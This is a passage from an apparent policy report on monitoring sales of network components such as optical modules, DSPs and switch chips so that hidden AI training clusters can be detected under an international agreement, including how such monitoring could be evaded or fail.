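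| | DSPs | EMLs |
|---|---|---|
| Loose parts in stock at the start | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Deliveries reported by suppliers | 1,000,000 | 4,200,000 |
| **Total to account for** | **1,060,000** | **4,500,000** |
| In modules reported as sold | 930,000 | 3,720,000 |
| In unsold modules added to stock | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Reported scrap | 30,000 | 330,000 |
| Loose parts in stock at the end | 50,000 | 250,000 |
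| **Unexplained** | **30,000** | **120,000** |

Four lasers are missing for every missing DSP, as they would be if the assembler had made 30,000 modules without reporting them. If it had only miscounted its DSPs, or sold some of them separately, its laser records would still balance. But the same parts would be missing if 30,000 finished modules had failed their final test and never been recorded as scrap. To tell the two cases apart, the monitor would need to see the failed modules, so the duty should require assemblers to keep scrap until an inspector has counted it.

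Timing differences can create false gaps. This assembler receives about 77,000 DSPs a week. If its suppliers record a chip when it ships and the assembler records it a week later, chips in transit appear only in the suppliers' records. Quarterly totals still match if deliveries are steady, but if weekly deliveries rise by 20 percent over the quarter, about 15,000 more chips are in transit at the end than at the start, and these seem to be missing. Matching individual shipments instead of quarterly totals would remove this error. Free replacements for faulty modules also need their own entry, because they never appear as sales.

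Some uncertainty would remain because assemblers make honest mistakes in counting scrap and stock. Suppose these mistakes produce a typical error (one standard deviation) of 12,000 DSPs a quarter. If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest assembler would show a gap of 30,000 or more less than 1 percent of the time. A monitor that checked 12 such assemblers every quarter and investigated every gap above 24,000 could expect about one false alarm a year.

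A buyer who took the cluster's 300,000 modules from this assembler over a year would leave an obvious gap of 75,000 a quarter. If the buyer split the order evenly among ten such assemblers, each would have a gap of only 7,500 a quarter, well within the normal error. Adding up the accounts makes the loss easier to detect, because random errors partly cancel while real losses accumulate. Over ten assemblers and four quarters, the typical error in the total is about 76,000 DSPs, and the missing 300,000 are about four times that. This method fails if the errors share a cause, for example if every assembler routinely underreports scrap.

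Spares held by data center operators cause a similar problem. If operators kept 5 percent of the 63 million fast modules expected to ship in 2026 as spares, about 3 million modules would be outside any working network, enough for ten hidden clusters. Operators would therefore have to report the modules in their warehouses as well as those they have installed.

### The closest proposals

Scher and Thiergart come closest to describing such a duty. Their catalog of 37 ways to locate AI chips includes a supply chain registry, in which companies that are bottlenecks in chip production would register their production facilities with a central verifier. The registry would not cover sales, but another entry in the catalog would have companies document every transfer and storage of components along the chip supply chain. Scher and Thiergart also consider having intelligence agencies and an international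 body track raw materials and parts, including chipmaking machines. They think this would take one to three years to set up, and doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

These entries are all about making AI chips, and none mentions modules, DSPs, lasers or switch chips. The closest is the entry on financial intelligence, which mentions purchases of "other data center components". Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their time estimates, which assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks.

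One proposal would divide a data center into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The groups could run a finished model for users but could not efficiently train a large one together. Records of module and switch deliveries could help check whether a site follows this limit, since a site that did would have little reason to order thousands of fast modules to connect the groups.

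The RAND paper's entry on data center suppliers mentions specialized components without naming any. Baker and colleagues discuss network hardware mainly as a place to attach taps, which would record a sample of the data passing between servers so a verifier could check what a declared cluster was computing.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also proposes logging network traffic inside declared data centers. It describes how a state could use inspections, monitored entrances and tamper-evident equipment to show that a building contains only certain hardware. Both measures apply only to buildings the state has already declared, while a reporting duty on component makers would help find undeclared ones.

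The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* pairs mandatory reports with supply chain records in the same way, but only for accelerators.

### What American law requires now

US export law assigns products a control number that helps determine when a sale abroad needs a license. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the system. In October 2022 it created new numbers for certain advanced computing chips and for computers that contain them, and restricted exports for supercomputers, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Scher and Thiergart write that the chip rules depend on total performance, performance density and whether the maker markets the chip for data centers.

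Switch chips and DSPs probably fall outside the rules for advanced computing chips, because a switch chip mostly moves data and a DSP does a narrow, fixed set of calculations on one module's signal. A search found no published export control number for Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 or Marvell's Ara. In August 2023, Broadcom's *GoClass*, an online lookup for export and tariff codes, listed one of the company's small Ethernet chips under 5A991, a category for less sensitive telecommunications products. These usually need a license only for embargoed countries, blacklisted buyers or certain military uses. That chip handles a single network connection, so it is weak evidence about a chip with 512 ports.

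An ordinary sale of DSPs to a module assembler probably needs no export license, and the seller need not know which data center will receive the module. Innolight and Eoptolink buy their fast DSPs from Broadcom and Marvell, and Dongshan Precision could reserve 10 million for a single year. Sales on that scale would be difficult if each order needed individual approval. The Next Platform's statement that American restrictions cover switch chips may refer to particular buyers, such as Huawei, or to particular uses. Marvell tells customers that some of its products may need a license if sold to military users, and that it has to screen transactions for prohibited buyers.

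Avellar and Grunewald explain that exporters must already file the details of a shipment electronically before it leaves the United States. BIS, the customs service and the Census Bureau can see these filings, but the public cannot. The filings are unlikely to cover most DSPs, because a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a contractor packages in Malaysia can reach a Chinese assembler without entering the United States. The reporting duty would therefore have to apply to the company that sells the chip, wherever the chip travels.

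US record-keeping rules also leave out inventory logs, which a monitor would need for the accounts in the table above. BIS does require these logs from one group, the operators in its Data Center Validated End User program, who must also report twice a year. According to BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, the program allows exports of "items necessary for a data center" to operators abroad whom BIS has approved in advance. It excludes countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The program shows that the United States can make inventory reports a condition of trade, though it applies to operators of known sites.

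Broadcom and Marvell sell both directly and through distributors, and their company-wide revenue figures do not show how many DSPs or switch chips they sell each way. Avellar and Grunewald note that Nvidia and server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they know the reseller plans to divert them. A seller that notices warning signs must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are also subject to US export law, but US officials may be unable to see their records without an agreement between governments. A reporting duty would have to bind resellers directly, and other countries would have to enforce it.

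### Trade secrets and state secrets

Component makers would object that the reports contain some of their most valuable information. Orders by customer would reveal to a competitor which cloud company was about to build a large network. A laser maker's scrap figures would show how good its production process was.

Baker and colleagues consider declarations of who owns AI chips less sensitive than declarations of how the owners use them. The latter would include model weights and training code. Delivery records for modules and switches are closer to declarations of ownership. The exporters' filings also show that a government can collect shipment data without publishing it, though companies may trust a foreign or international monitor less than their own government.

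Cryptography could reduce how much the monitor learns. Harack and colleagues suggest recording data center traffic through cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix a message's content without revealing it. A seller and buyer could do the same with an invoice by adding a long random number known only to them and computing a code from the result. If both sent the monitor the same code, it would know that their invoices matched without learning the price or quantity.

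The totals in the accounts could go to an independent auditor, who would tell the monitor only the size of any unexplained gap. Baker and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI models, in which a secure computer cluster takes in large amounts of confidential data but releases little more than a finding on compliance.

Secret government sites are a harder problem. A military is unlikely to report the address of a classified data center, but if the rules let sellers write "undisclosed government site" on a delivery, a state could hide a cluster at such a site. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, which they consider the central political challenge for some AI agreements. One compromise would be to report the number of modules going to these sites without the addresses, and let inspectors visit a few of the sites under strict conditions.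 This would at least limit the size of any cluster a state could hide at them.

### Cost

Component makers already keep invoices and stock records, so their main cost would be converting these to a common format. The FCC estimates that a parts list costs up to $10,000 per product, which suggests that preparing these lists would be cheap for a company such as Innolight.

Checking the reports would probably cost more. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and think even the $450 million budget requested for 2027 would not be enough. They suggest private auditors accredited by BIS could do much of the checking, but no accreditation system exists yet. Software could also compare the documents.

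They consider it infeasible to follow the paperwork for every AI chip, and recommend tracing a random sample from manufacturer to final site. The case for sampling is stronger for modules because there are far more of them than accelerators. If a hidden cluster took 0.5 percent of a year's modules and their paperwork gave false addresses, a random sample of 1,000 modules would have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would then have to notice that the module was not at its recorded address, and they might be deceived. US prosecutors allege that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro used dummy servers to fool inspectors.

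Sampling cannot find modules that an assembler never reported making. Only a comparison of the parts it received with the modules it reported building would show that some were missing, so a monitor would need complete totals from companies as well as physical checks on a small sample.

### Trust in American records

Broadcom, Marvell and Nvidia are subject to US law, so Washington could easily obtain their records, but Beijing could easily doubt them. Chinese officials could fear that the United States would use the reports to study Chinese industry or choose sanctions targets. They could also suspect that it would order American companies to leave out sales to a secret American project. American officials have the same reasons to distrust records that only China's commerce ministry can see, such as those from its indium phosphide licenses.

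Sending the reports to an international body would help with access, but it would not prove they were true. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national governments instead of finding them itself. Governments would want to check the reports against their own evidence, whichever body received them.

The industry's division between the two countries provides some of that evidence. American companies supply most of the fast DSPs, and Chinese companies build most of the modules. Innolight sells mostly to large American cloud companies, so Beijing could use its sales records to estimate independently how much network equipment American companies were buying. Washington could likewise use Marvell's and Broadcom's deliveries to estimate how many modules Innolight could have built. If either government told its companies to hide something, the other might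 notice a discrepancy with its own companies' records.

This check would work best for modules that Chinese companies sell to American operators. China would have no records of its own for a hidden American cluster built with modules from Coherent or Fabrinet, and neither would the United States for a Chinese cluster built only with Chinese parts. A US ban on Chinese modules would also remove much of what China could check, which might make it less willing to accept American records.

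### Whether accelerator tracking is enough

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that a duty on component makers might be unnecessary. If officials track every new accelerator from the factory to a monitored site, hidden sites can contain only accelerators made before the agreement. Inspectors would then have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this tracking technically sufficient for now, because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging of accelerators.

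Older accelerators are the main gap. Koopmanschap and Barten count 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a specific company, with 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million to other owners, including smaller known companies. They expect that further work would trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for. If the owners moved a million accelerators to new sites and connected them with an all-optical three-tier network, which needs six modules per accelerator, they would need 6 million modules, nearly a tenth of the 2026 supply of fast ones. Purchases on that scale should be visible in component makers' reports even if nobody knew where the accelerators came from.

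However, most of those accelerators probably already have a network. If a hidden cluster was complete before the agreement, new reports would show only its replacement parts. If 1 percent of its 300,000 modules failed each year, its owner would need just 3,000 new ones. To find such a cluster, the monitor would have to go through the sellers' old invoices.

Component reports could also show that a declared site was larger than its owner admitted. A site with 10,000 declared accelerators, each with one 800G port, could use up to 60,000 modules in a full three-tier network. If it received 300,000, the owner would have to explain the other 240,000. Smaller differences would be weak evidence because network designs vary widely.

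The value of this cross-check depends on how independent it is of accelerator tracking. Suppose accelerator tracking has a 20 percent chance of missing a hidden cluster and component reports have a 60 percent chance. If the two fail independently, both will miss it 12 percent of the time. If the same false paperwork defeats both, the figure stays at 20 percent. That could easily happen when Nvidia or a distributor supplies accelerators, switches and modules in one order. Reports from the DSP makers would be a better check, because Marvell and Broadcom deliver to module assemblers and would not be involved in that order.

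## How upstream monitoring could be evaded or fail

A buyer could order modules openly from an honest assembler and then send them somewhere other than the declared address. DSP makers' reports can't expose this, though they can expose an assembler that hides part of its output. Smugglers have already diverted AI accelerators this way, even though governments watch accelerators much more closely than network parts.

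### Diversion after a lawful sale

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with evading US controls on exports of AI chips to China by diverting servers made by Super Micro, which is not a defendant. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, using false documents that named it as the end user. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of these servers went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. The hypothetical cluster's 300,000 modules would cost about $120 million, less than a quarter of the value of the servers allegedly sent to China in those weeks.

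One of the three, a contractor, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports 14 defendants in five American prosecutions and a Taiwanese indictment alleging that 74 of 130 servers entered China. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of a company owner accused of sending servers to China through third countries.

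Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators found. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had sent about 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. Epoch AI used two methods. The first added up the chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of resellers in China by their likely sales. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

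The export-side figure depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of it, though Epoch AI considers anything from 10 percent to well over half plausible. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, against Epoch AI's 169,000, but this agreement is weak confirmation because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS. C4ADS (2026) thinks its own count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low, since it covers six months of government records and only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

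If 3 percent of the 63 million fast modules expected in 2026 were diverted, they would be enough for six of the hypothetical clusters. But a reporting requirement might prevent diversion better than export controls do. Export controls made chips scarce in China, where resellers may charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A rule that let anyone buy modules as long as the sale was recorded would not create that profit, though sellers might take it less seriously because modules are cheap.

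Diversion weakens module records the most, and DSP and laser records can't make up for it. Switches are easier to track because the cluster needs fewer than 2,000 of them, so inspectors could check each one.

In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at a buyer's premises, but prosecutors allege that these were dummies standing in for equipment already in China. Inspectors therefore need to see equipment working. A switch can read the serial number stored in each module plugged into it, so inspectors could compare a list from running switches with the sellers' invoices, if they trusted the switches' software.

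A monitor could also check whether a buyer can use what it orders. According to the indictment, the Southeast Asian company lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it was buying. A buyer of 300,000 modules would need power for about 50,000 accelerators, or at least 50 megawatts. If it had no contract for that much electricity and was not a known reseller, the monitor should ask questions before delivery. US regulators have moved toward earlier checks too. In November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would require a license for advanced chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand), with an exception for companies that have their headquarters in the United States.

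Investigators can check a seller's account against foreign customs data without visiting a site. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a free-trade zone. The same comparison would work for modules and switches that cross a border if both countries classified them in the same detail.

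Detecting smuggling quickly may be the hardest part. Prosecutors brought the Super Micro charges about ten months after the shipments of April and May 2025, although officials had already put a hold on sales to the buyer. Epoch AI notes that past smuggling is easier to detect than a shipment is to intercept, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier deals. Late detection is enough to punish a smuggler, but under an agreement on AI, ten months could be long enough for a hidden cluster to finish training a model.

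### Stock bought before the first report

Governments would need time to negotiate a reporting duty, and anyone planning a hidden site could use that time to stock up. Ordinary companies also buy ahead of trade restrictions. On August 4, 2026, when Reuters reported the FCC's draft ban on new Chinese transceivers, Schuman (2026), in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, quoted the consultant Aman Mahapatra, who advised companies to secure the optics for everything they planned to build through 2028 before the rule came out. He expected panic buying to use up non-Chinese capacity between the announcement and the start of a ban. Schuman gives no sales figures, so the article doesn't show how many companies followed the advice.

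The optics shortage makes stockpiling harder, but a hidden cluster needs only a small share of total output. Scher and Thiergart estimate that tracking the chip supply chain would take up to three years to set up. If a reporting requirement for network parts took as long and module makers kept shipping at the 2026 rate, they would deliver about 190 million fast modules before the first report. The cluster's 300,000 would be 0.16 percent of that total. The shortage has also led cloud builders to use more suppliers, so the monitor would have more old records to search.

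Old stock weakens monitoring most at the module layer, because the owner can install finished modules without help from a factory. Loose DSPs and lasers are useful only to someone who controls a module assembler. Indium phosphide wafers would be the easiest to store, since the whole cluster would need just 34, but only a laser maker could use them.

The usual way to account for existing hardware is a baseline inventory, a count of what everyone holds on the day the rules start. Scher and Thiergart propose this for accelerators. Owners would report where their chips are, inspectors would visit and count them, and security cameras would then show whether any left. For network parts, the monitor could subtract declared modules from the total that makers had shipped. Makers will have shipped at least 105 million modules of 400G or faster in 2025 and 2026 combined. If bad records, lost spares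 and uncounted scrap left just 1 percent of these unexplained, that would be more than a million modules, enough for three hidden clusters.

A monitor would probably learn more by starting with large orders. Sellers could list every past order above, say, 10,000 modules, and each buyer would have to show where the modules are now. This requires old invoices, so governments could order companies to keep them as soon as talks begin, long before any reporting duty takes effect. Keeping these records would not reveal much to competitors or foreign states, because the records would stay with the companies. Checking only large orders would miss a buyer who had split its purchases into small ones, but that buyer would have had to plan the project years ahead.

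Replacement orders would expose a stockpile only slowly, since a reserve of 15,000 spares would last five years at a failure rate of 1 percent. Upgrades are more likely to reveal the owner, because 800G modules can't serve the full bandwidth of newer accelerators with 1.6T ports. A stockpile loses value as accelerators improve, but an agreement that slowed AI development might also slow that improvement and keep the stockpile useful for longer.

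### Supply that never passes a monitored firm

A state with its own industry could evade a reporting duty by ordering parts from domestic companies and forbidding them to disclose the sales. This is the most serious weakness for anyone monitoring China from outside, because Chinese companies already assemble most of the world's modules, and some also make lasers and indium phosphide wafers.

Chinese module makers still depend on American DSPs, and Counterpoint Research reports that they also buy lasers and optical chips from Lumentum, Coherent and Mitsubishi Electric. But a secret project could accept worse parts than commercial modules use.

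Such a project would need only a small share of a large foundry's capacity. With 640 chips on each wafer, as before, and only a tenth of them working, the foundry would have to process about 4,700 wafers to supply the cluster's 300,000 DSPs. Large foundries can process tens of thousands of wafers a month. Designing a chip that works at the required speed would be harder, and it is unclear from public evidence whether a Chinese company can do that today. If the design failed, the project could use linear-drive modules, a different type of laser or a network with fewer switches, so a monitor can't assume that a shortage of one part would stop it.

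Records of Chinese modules, lasers and wafers would therefore become less useful first, and records of high-speed DSPs and the fastest switch chips would probably stay useful longest. How long depends on how quickly Chinese chip designers progress, which a monitor could track from outside. If Chinese module exports grew while Broadcom and Marvell's deliveries to Chinese assemblers did not, the assemblers must have found another source. A monitor could also buy Chinese modules on the open market each quarter and open them to see whose chips they contain. Neither method would reveal chips made in small numbers for one state project and never sold commercially.

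At that point the monitor could no longer rely on supplier records and would have to look for the site itself. Harack and colleagues distinguish cooperative verification, in which a state helps prove its own compliance, from unilateral methods such as satellite imagery and intelligence work. They think unilateral methods can reveal a state's activities in broad outline, including its investments in computing and power supply, but provide little reliable information about what its computers are doing. A large new power connection to a building with no declared purpose would be a reason to ask for an inspection. Intelligence agencies could also look for the foundry or the engineers.

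### Training that needs less communication

All the estimates of how many parts a cluster needs assume that its accelerators exchange data constantly. When many groups of accelerators train one model, each group uses different data to calculate how the model's parameters should change. In ordinary training, the groups combine these changes, called gradients, after every step, so they need a fast back-end network. Groups that only run a finished model (inference) can serve their own users without exchanging data with each other.

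Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested this difference in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They worked with the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and studied the cap on network traffic that Scher and Thiergart had suggested for declared data centers. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 accelerators, by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. They then trained two small language models on the two servers and separately ran models that generate text, images and video.

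| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second, sustained |
| Low-communication training | Nothing most of the time, with bursts of 0.15 to 0.2 gigabytes a second |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 0.7 megabytes a second |
| Text generation | About 10 kilobytes a second on average |

The low-communication test used DiLoCo, a published training method, with two servers that each trained alone for 500 steps before averaging their results. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin could still detect the training because its bursts of traffic were far above their alert threshold of 1 megabyte a second. Inference traffic stayed below the threshold except while the model was loading.

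That success does not carry over to a hidden cluster, because the monitor was software installed on the servers, and nobody can install software at a site they don't know about. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version trivial to deceive even at a declared site, since the operator controls the machines that do the measuring. The hundredfold fall in traffic is the important result for a search that relies on sales of network parts, because it suggests how much of the network a hidden cluster might do without.

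Sarbakysh and Moskvin also estimate the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters. Every group of accelerators would send and receive about 1.3 terabytes of gradients per step. With ten seconds per step, that averages about 1.1 terabits a second in each direction. Cutting this traffic a hundredfold would leave about 11 gigabits a second, which a single ordinary data center link could carry. If copper connected the accelerators within groups of 72, a cluster of 50,000 accelerators would have about 700 groups, and perhaps 2,000 ordinary modules could connect them instead of 300,000 fast ones.

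This is close to a worst case. The experiment had only two groups and small models, so it gives no evidence that training across 700 groups would make the same progress. Groups that rarely synchronize drift apart, and an operator might have to use many more accelerator-hours to reach the same result. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that reinforcement learning and methods that adjust only a small fraction of a model's parameters may need less traffic than the training they measured, but they didn't test either. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, and most of the work is inference. A hidden site used only for inference would barely need a back-end network.

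Harack and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that training spread over many sites will lose little efficiency, and conclude that rules would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. Scher and Thiergart expect that states violating an agreement would use highly distributed training to avoid detection. This is a main reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret sites, since a secret project needs accelerators wherever it puts them. In practice, they would still track both chips and data centers.

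Like accelerators, DSPs and switch chips come from few companies, but spreading out a training run reduces the number it needs, which makes monitoring them less useful. Switch chips would lose the most value as evidence, since a dozen ordinary switches could replace the cluster's 1,950, and an order that small would not attract attention. Long-distance DSPs would also become a weaker clue to training split among cities, because 11 gigabits a second of traffic fits on a leased telecom line.

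The monitor's best response is to track accelerators and back this up with other evidence, such as power use and reports from staff. It should also not treat a lack of network orders as a sign that no cluster exists. At declared sites, component reports would still show that an operator had built the fast network that conventional training needs.

### How the problem differs by evader

The chance of finding a hidden cluster depends on who is hiding it. Scher and Thiergart regard well-resourced states as the main threat and suggest reading their work as an answer to how the United States and China could check on each other. Component records would be most useful against less powerful evaders.

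| Evader | Weakness that matters most | Records that would hold up best | Evidence to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small private actor | Diversion through resellers | Module and switch sales, down to the last reseller | Power contracts, staff reports, cloud customer records |
| State without a chip industry | Diversion through third countries | Foreign makers' shipments at every layer | Trading partners' customs data |
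| China | Domestic supply | Deliveries of American DSPs and switch chips | Opened modules, satellite images, intelligence |
| United States | Sales that companies leave out on government orders | Chinese module sales, Taiwanese foundry totals | Allied and Chinese intelligence, whistleblowers |

A small private actor does not control customs officers, inspectors or courts. It has to buy from the same sellers as everyone else, and its employees can report it without betraying their country. The weak point in monitoring it would be small resellers. It could also rent accelerators instead of building a site. Chinese customers already rent them in data centers abroad, which US rules generally allow and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out. If a private evader did the same, component records would show only a declared data center with a normal network, and the monitor would have to question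 the cloud company about its customers.

A state without a chip industry would have to import every module, DSP, laser and switch chip, so it would control none of the makers' records. Its orders would also be easier to notice in its own imports than in world sales. If its declared data centers needed 100,000 fast modules a year, a hidden cluster that needed another 300,000 would quadruple the total. But the state could refuse to admit inspectors, forge end-user papers or route goods through a neighbor, as smugglers are accused of doing for Chinese buyers. A friendly state's supplier could also help. If that supplier were Chinese, American DSP records would still cover the DSPs in its modules but would not show that the modules had gone to a third country.

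China could combine several of these methods. It has domestic module makers, old stocks and smuggled accelerators, and its companies need no permission from abroad to connect those accelerators. Comparing DSP deliveries to Chinese assemblers with exports of finished modules would do more to limit a large Chinese program than to reveal a single site. A program that needed millions of modules would leave a large gap in those figures unless it relied on Chinese chips or linear-drive modules.

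The United States could hide a site by ordering Broadcom, Marvell and Nvidia to leave deliveries to it out of their reports. Foreign records would be a weak check, because TSMC's totals are too imprecise to reveal one cluster and the site's builders could avoid Chinese module makers. A Chinese monitor would so learn more from inspecting sites than from tracking component sales, but the United States would have to agree to the inspections.
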